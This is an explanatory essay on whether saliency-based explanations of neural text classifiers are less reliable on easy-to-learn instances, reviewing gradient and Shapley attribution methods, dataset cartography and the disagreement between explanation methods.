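# Whether explanations of neural text models are less reliable on easy-to-learn instances, and why

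## Saliency scores and how quickly a model learns an instance

Neural networks that classify text are hard to inspect. A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative turns each word into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable parameters, and outputs a probability for each label. The intermediate numbers don't give a readable reason for the prediction. Saliency methods try to explain a trained model's prediction on a given text by scoring each token (a word or a piece of a word) for its importance to that prediction.

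The many methods for computing saliency scores often give different scores for the same prediction. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) compared four of them and found less agreement on texts that a model learned quickly and kept classifying correctly than on texts whose predicted label kept changing during training. One would expect the opposite, since the grounds for an easy prediction ought to be easy to find. Whether the low agreement makes explanations of easy texts less reliable depends on what saliency scores measure and how "easy" is defined.

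### How saliency methods score a text

Jukić and colleagues illustrate saliency scores with invented numbers for a one-line review, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". In one version, the scores rise by 0.01 per word from 0.01 for "The" to 0.06 for "is", and "great" gets 1.00. A reader would conclude that the model classified the review as positive almost entirely because of its last word. Many methods also allow negative scores, which mark tokens that counted against the prediction. The scores apply to one trained model and one instance, meaning one input text with its label.

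Most of the methods discussed here use gradients with respect to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, because a gradient can't be taken with respect to the word itself. Here $x_i$ is one of these numbers and $f(x)$ is the model's output for the label in question. Each method scores every $x_i$, and a common way to get a single score for the word is to add up the scores within its embedding.

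The simplest recipe is gradient times input:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes for small changes in $x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output changes if the input is set to zero. This estimate follows a straight line from the current input back to zero, so it is accurate only if the function is nearly straight over that range. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

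Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the way instead of only at the end point. It needs a reference input $x'$, a neutral input against which to compare the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the argument of $f$ moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one. In the flat example with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and advise users to check that the resulting scores add up to this difference.

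For text, they use all-zero embeddings as the reference input, though they acknowledge that no sentence has such embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. This is a reasonable convention, but the choice of reference affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half when the reference is $(0, 0)$, but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 when the reference is $(1, 0)$.

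DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also starts from a reference input. It runs that input through the network and records the value of every neuron, then runs the real input and works with the differences. If a neuron's value $t$ differs from its reference value by $\Delta t$, the contributions $C$ of the inputs to that neuron must add up to exactly that difference:

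$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

If the neuron forms a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its difference from reference. If the neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single input, the basic rule replaces the gradient with the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the slope of the straight line joining the reference point to the actual point. These ratios, which Shrikumar and colleagues call multipliers, combine backward through the layers much as derivatives do, so one backward pass scores every token. On the flat example, DeepLIFT also gives a score of 1. In a deep network, though, its scores can depend on wiring that doesn't affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores.

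The Shapley value has its origin in game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of their SHAP scores. With tokens as the players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the model's output with only the tokens in $S$ present. One can read the formula as a procedure. Add the tokens one at a time in some order, note how far the output moves when token $i$ arrives, and average that movement over every possible order. The seven words of the Rashomon review have 128 subsets, which is manageable. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, and many reviews are far longer.

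Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP are approximations for neural networks. Deep-SHAP passes DeepLIFT's multipliers backward, now defined through Shapley values, with the average input as the reference. Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs drawn from the data:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x', \alpha} \left[ (x_i - x_i') \, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

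with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1.

Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, all of which need one or more reference inputs. Gradient times input has no setting for a reference, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly compares the input with zeros. Only the bare gradient uses no reference. Each SHAP variant builds on one of the other two methods compared, so some resemblance between the scores in each pair would be unsurprising even if both methods were wrong.

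Even with a fixed reference input, saliency scores depend on the rule for dividing credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$ because it sets the minimum. The Shapley value assigns half to each, because the output is zero if either number stays at its reference value. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

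### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. The scores for the Rashomon review are plausible because any English speaker would point to "great". But if every training review with the title "Rashomon" happened to be positive and the model had come to rely on the title, the same scores would be unfaithful, though just as plausible.

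An explanation that looks wrong may also be accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to recognize what kind of answer a question calls for. Integrated Gradients mostly picked out sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number. But for a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, it marked "charles" as a trigger for a yes/no answer. The name is an absurd reason for that answer, but the model may well have relied on it, and Sundararajan and colleagues read this as an undesirable correlation.

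Jacovi and Goldberg worry that people will mistake plausible explanations for faithful ones. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do a task without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be false.

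"Reliable" has to mean faithful here, and there is no ground truth for checking faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will always fail to match it on some input. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space. Whether saliency scores are less faithful on easy-to-learn instances is a question of this kind, and answering it requires a way to identify those instances.

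### Dataset cartography

That way comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. Training a network usually takes several epochs, or passes through the training data. At the end of each epoch one can record the probability that the model gives to the true label of each instance. Swayamdipta and colleagues summarize the record with two numbers. For instance $i$ with text $x_i$ and true label $y_i^*$, over $E$ epochs, they are

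$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \bigl( p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i \bigr)^2}$$

The mean $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the training confidence and the standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is the variability. A coarser statistic, correctness, is the fraction of epochs in which the model classified the instance correctly. Jukić and colleagues add closeness, $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the training confidence, and credit it to a 2017 paper by Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum. Closeness peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, so in a two-class task it measures how near an instance is to the point where the model's answer changes.

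Here are three made-up instances from a two-class task, with the probability of the true label after each of five epochs:

| True-label probability, epochs 1 to 5 | Training confidence | Variability | Correct epochs | Closeness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90, .95, .97, .98, .99 | .96 | .03 | 5 of 5 | .04 | easy-to-learn |
| .35, .70, .45, .60, .40 | .50 | .13 | 2 of 5 | .25 | ambiguous |
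| .10, .05, .08, .04, .03 | .06 | .03 | 0 of 5 | .06 | hard-to-learn |

The name "hard-to-learn" can be misleading. With only two labels, a probability of .06 for the true label means .94 for the other, so the model is confidently and consistently wrong rather than uncertain. Closeness barely distinguishes this instance from the easy one. In a task with three or more labels, a low true-label probability can also mean that the model is dividing probability among several labels.

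Researchers define the groups differently. Swayamdipta and colleagues call an instance ambiguous if its variability is high, whatever its training confidence. Jukić and colleagues also require training confidence near the decision threshold. For their comparison, they choose representative instances by how many of five epochs the model classifies them correctly in: five for easy-to-learn, two or three for ambiguous, and none for hard-to-learn. An instance whose confidence stays around .55 in every epoch would count as easy-to-learn by this method, although its training confidence is mediocre.

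None of these statistics depends on the order of the epochs, either. For example, suppose an instance's probabilities run .10, .30, .80, .95, .98. Its variability is a high .36 and the model classifies it correctly three times out of five, so it is ambiguous by either standard, even though the model changed its answer only once. The "ambiguous" category therefore includes instances the model learned late as well as instances on which its answer never settled.

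### What the three groups contain

Swayamdipta and colleagues plotted training confidence against variability for four English datasets, using RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model that they trained further on each task. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two candidates fills a blank, which is meant to require common sense. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The four plots looked alike, and easy-to-learn instances were the largest group in each dataset.

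To measure what each group contributes, they trained new models on a third of the data at a time. On WinoGrande, the third with the highest variability gave 78.7% accuracy on the dataset's own validation set and 87.6% on a separately collected test set, compared with 79.7% and 86.0% for the full data. A model learns little more from instances it already handles from the first epoch. The third with the highest training confidence did worse than a random third on both sets, with 69.4% and 83.9% against 73.3% and 85.6%.

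Models still needed some easy instances to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it never performed better than chance, even after several restarts, although random subsets of the same size could train a model. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous instances with easy ones was enough for training to succeed.

Some hard-to-learn instances are mislabelled. In one SNLI item, the first sentence has a group of men driving a blue car and the second has one woman driving it, but the pair is labelled as if the second followed from the first. To test the link with labelling errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing instances from the easy group, and retrained the model. Training confidence fell on the flipped instances, and a simple classifier using only training confidence perfectly separated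 flipped from clean instances in a held-out sample.

They then ran this classifier on the original data, and two of the team relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the instances the classifier flagged were mislabelled or too unclear to label, compared with 13% of the rest. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. The 67% and 76% apply to the flagged instances, not to the hard-to-learn group as a whole. The classifier flagged only 31 of about 40,000 instances in WinoGrande and around 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI.

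If an instance is mislabeled, a model that confidently disagrees with the label may be right, and a saliency method applied to its prediction would then be explaining a correct answer. If explanations turned out to be less faithful on hard-to-learn instances, this could not simply be attributed to the model's errors.

### Easy, typical and confidently predicted

Whether an instance is easy to learn depends on the model and the dataset it is trained on. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training confidence and variability were fairly stable across training runs with different random starts (the average correlation between runs on WinoGrande was at least .75), but that the same instance could fall into a different group with a different type of model.

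Instances that are easy for a model are often easy for people too. SNLI's development set has five human labels per instance, and Swayamdipta and colleagues checked how often each annotator matched the majority of the other four. Annotators agreed most on instances with high training confidence, and variability added little information beyond training confidence. But the overlap is partial. For example, people can easily see that a woman driving does not follow from men driving, but that instance was hard for the model only because its label was wrong.

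Being easy to learn is also different from being typical of the data. A typical instance resembles many others but could still carry the wrong label, and an oddly worded review may be easy because it contains one decisive word. There is some evidence that the two properties are related. Jukić and colleagues measured how far each instance lay from its nearest neighbour in the model's internal representation and found a correlation of −.53 with training confidence, averaged over their datasets. Instances with high training confidence therefore tend to lie in crowded regions. But this correlation accounts for only a little over a quarter of the variation, and training itself shaped the representation in which the distances were measured, so it is weak grounds for treating "easy" and "typical" as synonyms.

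Easy-to-learn instances are most likely to be confused in practice with confidently predicted ones. A prediction is confident when the finished model gives its top label a high probability. Training confidence is the probability of the true label, averaged over all epochs. In the table, the hard-to-learn instance and the late learner are both confidently predicted, though neither is easy-to-learn. The first ends training with a probability of .97 for the wrong label, and the second with .98 for the right one.

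Someone who has only the finished model and a new, unlabelled text cannot compute training confidence, and substitutes for it are only rough approximations. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested one, which also needs the true label, on WinoGrande's development set. They repeatedly switched off random parts of a separately trained model and recorded the mean and spread of the true-label probability. These correlated with the confidence and variability measured during training at about .45 and .39, respectively.

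## The study that found low agreement on easy-to-learn text

Jukić and colleagues (preprint 2022; *Findings of ACL 2023*) wanted to make saliency methods agree more by changing how models are trained. After agreement rose, they examined which instances had gained the most. They grouped the instances by training record and found that the methods agreed less on easy-to-learn instances than on ambiguous ones, even in the base models, which they trained in the ordinary way. They did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of ease of learning, and the groups may differ in other ways that could also affect agreement.

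### Datasets, models and measurements

Neely, Schouten and colleagues had already compared explanation methods in *Order in the Court* (2021). They found low agreement overall, particularly for their more complex models and for tasks that involve comparing two texts. Jukić and colleagues reused two models and four saliency methods from that study, but used only tasks with a single text and two possible labels. Three of their four datasets are about films.

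| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts | F1, BiLSTM | F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Is a snippet about a film subjective or objective? | 7,000 | 2,000 | .92 | .93 |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 6,819 | 1,810 | .78 | .83 |
| TREC | Does a question ask about a thing or a person? | 1,987 | 486 | .89 | .92 |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 17,212 | 4,363 | .89 | .86 |

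F1 measures classification quality on the test texts, with 1 as a perfect score. TREC originally has more than two labels. Jukić and colleagues kept only the questions with the two most frequent labels, which makes TREC by far the smallest dataset.

The BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and computes a hidden state for each word, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. An attention layer weights the hidden states and adds them into a single vector for the whole text. The final layer computes the label from this vector. The BiLSTM has about 1.7 million parameters, while DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, has about 67 million. DistilBERT is a Transformer, so each token's hidden state can draw directly on all the other tokens. It had learned from a large body of text before Jukić and colleagues trained it on these tasks.

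They put the texts in lower case, removed punctuation and cut off anything after 200 tokens. They also dropped texts with fewer than three tokens, since a correlation over two tokens can only be perfect agreement or perfect disagreement. They trained each model for five epochs and repeated every run with five random seeds.

For a given trained model and text, each saliency method gives each token a score. The agreement between two methods is the Pearson correlation between their scores. It is 1 if one method's scores increase linearly with the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The published figures for each group are averages over all six pairs of the four methods.

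Agreement varies widely between pairs of methods. On the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP correlate at 1.00 on every dataset, so the average effectively counts one method twice. Counting it once would lower the BiLSTM's average agreement on TREC from .52 to .50. On DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agree most, with correlations between .54 and .71, followed by DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP at .30 to .51. Pairs that take one method from each of these two pairs correlate at only .17 to .30. The group figures are not broken down by pair, so low agreement on easy-to-learn text could come from all of the methods or mostly from one of them.

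Neely and colleagues had computed agreement on a subset of instances, but Jukić and colleagues computed it on the entire test set. Jukić and colleagues therefore left out LIME, a saliency method that fits a small, simple model around each text it explains. Running it on every test text for every training run would have taken too much computing time.

### Agreement in the three groups

Jukić and colleagues expected high agreement on easy-to-learn instances and lower agreement elsewhere. They offer this as an intuition without a detailed argument, but there is a plausible one. A text that the model classifies correctly from the first epoch presumably contains a clear cue, like "great" in the Rashomon review. Any decent saliency method should give that cue a high score, so the methods should agree. If the model's prediction keeps changing during training, the text presumably contains cues for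 both labels, and the methods can more easily differ in how they score them.

To test this, they compared instances that the model classified correctly in all five epochs (easy-to-learn), two or three epochs (ambiguous) and no epochs (hard-to-learn). The table shows the base model's average agreement in each group, next to each model's average over all test texts. The bottom row is the plain mean of the four datasets.

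| Dataset | Easy-to-learn | Ambiguous | Hard-to-learn | All test texts, DistilBERT | All test texts, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .28 | .48 | .40 | .31 | .66 |
| SST-2 | .24 | .36 | .30 | .28 | .65 |
| TREC | .33 | .50 | .32 | .35 | .52 |
| IMDB | .34 | .42 | .36 | .36 | .72 |
| Mean | .30 | .44 | .35 | .33 | .64 |

Agreement is highest for the ambiguous group on every dataset, exceeding agreement for the easy group by between .08 (IMDB) and .20 (SUBJ). It is still not high, since a correlation of .44 means that a linear fit to one method's scores accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other's, compared with 9% for a correlation of .30.

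Jukić and colleagues do not state which model the group figures come from, but it is almost certainly DistilBERT. Its overall average agreement lies between the lowest and highest group figures on every dataset, as expected if the groups make up most of the test texts. The BiLSTM's overall average is higher than all three group figures on every dataset. Averaging the two models would not fit either, because the result would be higher than all three group figures on SUBJ, SST-2 and IMDB. For the BiLSTM, the paper therefore probably gives no figures by group, only plots of agreement against training confidence and variability.

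Jukić and colleagues describe agreement on easy-to-learn instances as "very low", but at .30 it is close to DistilBERT's average of .33 for all texts. This is unsurprising, because DistilBERT classifies most texts correctly and the easy group is probably the largest. One could equally describe the result as unusually high agreement on a minority of ambiguous texts. That makes the finding less strange but no more reassuring for someone who wants to use saliency scores, because the methods then disagree on ordinary texts.

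### Ease of learning or confidence

Agreement is highest in the middle of the difficulty range and lower at both ends. The hard-to-learn group falls between the other two groups on three datasets and is practically level with the easy group on TREC. This suggests that difficulty itself does not raise agreement, because if it did, the hard-to-learn group should have the highest figures.

At both ends, the model keeps predicting the same label. With two labels, it can be as confident in the wrong one as in the right one. Low agreement may therefore be associated with the model's confidence in its prediction, right or wrong, rather than with how easily it learned the correct label.

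Suppose a sentiment model classifies the sarcastic line "a wonderful way to waste two hours" as positive at every epoch, with a probability of .97. The true label is negative, so the line is hard-to-learn. If agreement between the methods depends on confidence, it should be about the same for this line as for a sincere "a wonderful film" that the model also classifies as positive with a probability of .97. If agreement is low because the correct label was easy to learn, only the sincere line should have low agreement.

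Saliency methods work on a finished model. If two training runs ended with identical parameters, the same method with the same settings would give identical scores for both, however different the runs had been. How early a model learned an instance can therefore affect the scores only by leaving some trace in the finished network. High confidence is an obvious candidate for that trace, but it isn't the only one. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain many pieces of evidence for the same label, which makes the prediction insensitive to small changes in the input.

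The confidence reading fits TREC best, where agreement is nearly equal on easy and hard instances and much higher on ambiguous ones. It fits SUBJ less well, because agreement on hard instances is closer to that on ambiguous instances than to that on easy ones. The SUBJ result could still be an effect of confidence if DistilBERT is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, which the selection rule allows. A text whose true label has a probability of .45 at every epoch counts as hard-to-learn because the model is always wrong about it, even though the model is almost undecided.

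The ambiguous group also includes texts that the model learned late, and the finished model may be confident about those. If confidence lowers agreement, these texts reduce the group's average agreement, and the difference between confident and unconfident predictions is larger than the table shows.

One could separate the two readings by comparing agreement on early-learned and late-learned texts for which the finished model is equally sure of its answer. Jukić and colleagues do not report this comparison. They use closeness, which is the same for probabilities of .97 and .03, but correlate it with properties of the model's internal representation, not with agreement. For now, the confidence reading is a plausible interpretation of twelve averages. This reading matters in practice because the finished model's confidence, unlike training confidence, is available for a new, unlabelled text.

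### Limits of the group comparison

Jukić and colleagues ran significance tests on the group figures, but each test compares the base model with a retrained model within one group. They don't test the differences between groups or report how much the group averages varied from run to run. The best evidence that the pattern isn't noise is that the ambiguous group came out highest on all four datasets in the base model. If the three groups were interchangeable and the datasets independent, the same group would come out highest on all four about once in 27 times. The ambiguous group was also highest on all four in the retrained model. But the datasets aren't fully independent, since three share a subject and the same type of model probably produced all the figures.

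The number of texts in each group is also unknown. If the groups come from the test set, the F1 scores give a rough upper limit for the hard-to-learn group, because a text that is wrong at every epoch is also wrong at the epoch that Jukić and colleagues used for the F1 score. With an F1 of .92 on 486 questions, DistilBERT makes about 40 errors on TREC, so the hard-to-learn group there can hold a few dozen texts at most in a single run. By the same estimate, the model makes around 140 errors on SUBJ, 300 on SST-2 and 600 on IMDB. The difference between .32 and .33 on TREC is not meaningful, and even the larger differences on that dataset may be based on few texts. Texts that the model classified correctly once or four times out of five belong to none of the representative groups.

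The groups probably come from the test set, since Jukić and colleagues state that they computed agreement on all test texts, but they don't specify the split for the group comparison. Swayamdipta and colleagues built their groups from training instances. The choice changes what "easy-to-learn" means. A training text can be easy because the model has memorized its label after training on it once or twice. The model never trains on test texts, so one is easy only if what the model learned from other texts carries over to it from the start. Hard-to-learn training texts are also more likely than hard-to-learn test texts to be mislabelled or otherwise odd, because the model has failed to fit them even after training on their labels repeatedly.

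Another gap concerns the number that the saliency scores explain. A two-class model first computes a score $z$, which can be any real number, and then turns it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. Researchers can apply a saliency method to either, and the gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is .25 when the model is undecided and about .01 when $p$ is .99. At any single point it is the same for every token, so it can't change a correlation across tokens. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path from the reference input to the text. If it explains $p$, the part of the path where the model is undecided counts up to 25 times as much as the part where the model is nearly certain. DeepLIFT's basic rule instead multiplies all the token scores for $z$ by the same ratio,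 which leaves their correlations with other scores unchanged. Jukić and colleagues don't report whether they explained $p$ or $z$. If they explained $p$, that choice could itself have reduced the agreement between these two methods on confident predictions. Explaining $z$ would avoid this particular effect.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that, before treating a disagreement between methods as real, researchers first verify that the methods explain the same output for the same units of text, then compare their reference inputs, and then measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. Jukić and colleagues used ready-made implementations from Captum, a software library for explaining models, and presumably had all four methods explain the same output. But they do not report the reference inputs, the number of steps for Integrated Gradients or the number of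 random samples for Grad-SHAP. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from settings and approximation error, and it's unclear whether this share is the same in every group.

Text length could matter too. A single score can greatly change a correlation over five tokens, while a correlation over 200 tokens is steadier but may depend on a few strong words among many that barely matter. The datasets range from single questions to film reviews cut off at 200 tokens. Comparing groups within a dataset removes part of this problem, but IMDB reviews still vary widely in length. If long reviews tend to be easier because they repeat their verdict, or harder because they discuss both sides, the group averages reflect length as well as ease of learning. Comparing easy and ambiguous texts of the same length would have addressed this.

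### Whether the finding holds elsewhere

There appears to be no published replication of the group comparison on a larger or newer model as of October 2026. *Order in the Court* supports the broader observation that saliency methods often disagree, and disagree more on a Transformer, but it reports agreement for whole models and tasks, not for groups of instances with different training records.

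Jukić and colleagues note that DistilBERT is the only Transformer they tested and that their findings may not carry over to models pretrained on other tasks. DistilBERT learned by filling in hidden words, while most current language models learn by predicting the next token. It was small even when the study appeared and is far smaller than the language models in wide use now. The texts are also mostly in English.

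The tasks are also narrow, since all four involve assigning one of two labels to a single text. Jukić and colleagues expect higher agreement on tasks such as translation, where the model has to keep information about individual tokens in its hidden states, but they did not test this. They also left out the paired-text tasks on which Neely and colleagues found particularly low agreement. Three of the four datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped are paired-text tasks, and Jukić and colleagues used none of the four. Repeating the study on SNLI or MultiNLI would add a third label, and so would include texts on which the model is consistently wrong without high confidence in any one label. Such texts would help separate confidence from ease of learning, which is hard to do with only two labels.

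## What agreement between saliency methods can show

Low agreement between saliency methods on easy-to-learn text is a reason to distrust their explanations only if disagreement means that some of the scores are wrong. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because faithfulness has no ground truth and the methods are easy to compare with one another.

### How agreement became a test

The practice began with attention weights, which an attention layer like the BiLSTM's gives to the tokens and which many researchers presented as explanations. Jain and Wallace questioned this use in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). According to *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one from gradient times input and one from deleting each token in turn and recording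 the change in the output. The correlations were weak, and Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights don't explain predictions. They didn't regard gradient-based scores as ground truth, as Jukić and colleagues point out, but expected good measures of importance to agree closely.

Other researchers then used the test to support their own methods. If changing the attention mechanism brought its weights closer to the scores of an established saliency method, they took this as evidence that the weights had become more faithful. That reasoning holds only if the established methods are accurate, or at least agree with one another.

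A 2022 paper by Neely and colleagues, which grew out of *Order in the Court*, tested whether saliency methods agree. It compared LIME and the four methods that Jukić and colleagues later used, on 500 test texts from each of five datasets. On DistilBERT, the average rank correlation ranged across datasets from .39 to .55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and from .45 to .60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. No other pair of saliency methods got above .29 on any dataset. The correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT was .003 on pairs of questions from Quora.

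Neely and colleagues therefore advise against using rank correlation with other methods to evaluate attention weights, since no method has been established as a standard. They recommend instead that people check whether explanations fit their intuitions about the task. This would test plausibility, so it can't serve as the test of faithfulness that Jain and Wallace wanted agreement to provide.

Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the pattern "the disagreement problem" and found it in tabular data and images as well as text. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study was below .5 across six methods and four tasks.

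### Whether a prediction has one true ranking

Jukić and colleagues argue that if two saliency methods rank the tokens differently, at least one of them is unfaithful. They reason that a trained model has one set of parameters, so there can be only one ranking of the tokens by their importance to its prediction. The argument is valid if "importance" means the same thing for both methods.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that saliency methods often disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. They trained a network to predict the sum of four variables, one of them squared, and some random noise. One of the variables has an average of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. For an instance where that variable is exactly 2, three methods give different but correct values.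 The gradient is about 1, because raising the variable by one unit raises the outcome by one unit. Gradient times input gives about 2, which is what the variable adds compared with a value of zero. Integrated Gradients gives about 0 if the reference is the average instance, because the variable is exactly average.

Differences of this kind can even reverse a correlation. For $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ at the point $(1, 2, 3)$, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 with a reference of $(0, 0, 0)$, but 1, 0 and −1 with a reference of $(0, 2, 4)$. Both sets are exact, yet the correlation between them is −1.

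Koenen and Wright measured the methods' accuracy apart from such shifts by correlating each variable's scores with its known effects across 1,000 simulated test instances. Adding a constant to all of a variable's scores does not change this correlation. With average values as the reference, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT closely matched the known effects, as did their SHAP variants. Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different references.

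This is hard to carry over to text because the simulated variables were independent and their effects added up, whereas the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Jukić and colleagues also measured agreement across the tokens of a single text, where the shifts do affect agreement. There is also some evidence that references are not the main cause of disagreement. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, a filler with no content, as the reference wherever a method needed one, yet Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a rank correlation of only .05 to .22 on DistilBERT.

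The network's design may explain more of this. Sarpong and Commey restate a result that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule become equivalent for small changes in the input if the network consists of linear layers and functions that act on one number at a time and never reverse direction. The network also can't have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The result therefore doesn't cover DistilBERT, which has skip connections and attention layers that multiply values that depend on different tokens.

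Sarpong and Commey propose a general rule that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same reference, path from reference to input, definition of an absent feature, and way of perturbing the input. Under their protocol, researchers may report a substantive disagreement only after they have matched the output, units of text, references and definitions of absence, and have shown that approximation error is small.

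Applied strictly, the rule allows few comparisons. DeepLIFT doesn't follow a path of inputs, so it could never match Integrated Gradients on that point. Sarpong and Commey's own example of a disagreement that shows instability involves only one method, which ranks the features differently on repeated runs with the same settings.

I think a weaker version of the one-ranking argument survives, though. 

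People who look at highlighted words usually want to know which words led to the prediction. If two methods highlight different words, at least one set would mislead a reader who takes it as the full answer. Neither method has necessarily miscalculated, though, because each may be correct about something else.

Agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, because two methods can share an error. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes most methods are close to the truth, an assumption they cannot verify. The perfect correlation between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM is an extreme case of agreement. Koenen and Wright explain that Deep-SHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several references, so it returns DeepLIFT's own scores if all the references are the same. Whether that happened here is unclear, but a method that exactly reproduces another's scores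 provides no independent check on them.

### Kendall's tau and Pearson's r

The amount of disagreement also depends on how one measures it. Neely and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which considers only the order of the scores. For every pair of tokens, one checks whether both methods give the higher score to the same token. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

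$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Pearson's r also takes the size of the scores into account. For scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's r and show why by adding a second set of invented scores (B) to the ones for the Rashomon review (A):

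| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| B | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Seven words form 21 pairs. The two methods rank the six pairs that include "great" in the same order and the other 15 in opposite orders, so tau is (6 − 15)/21, or −.43. Pearson's r is .99. Most readers would consider these two explanations nearly identical, but tau makes them look opposed because of differences among words that barely matter.

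But the high value of r depends entirely on the word "great". Without it, both measures are −1. If each method gives one of seven words a score of 1 and the rest 0, r is 1 when the top word is the same for both methods and −.17 when it isn't. When one word dominates the scores, r mostly reflects whether it is the same word for both methods.

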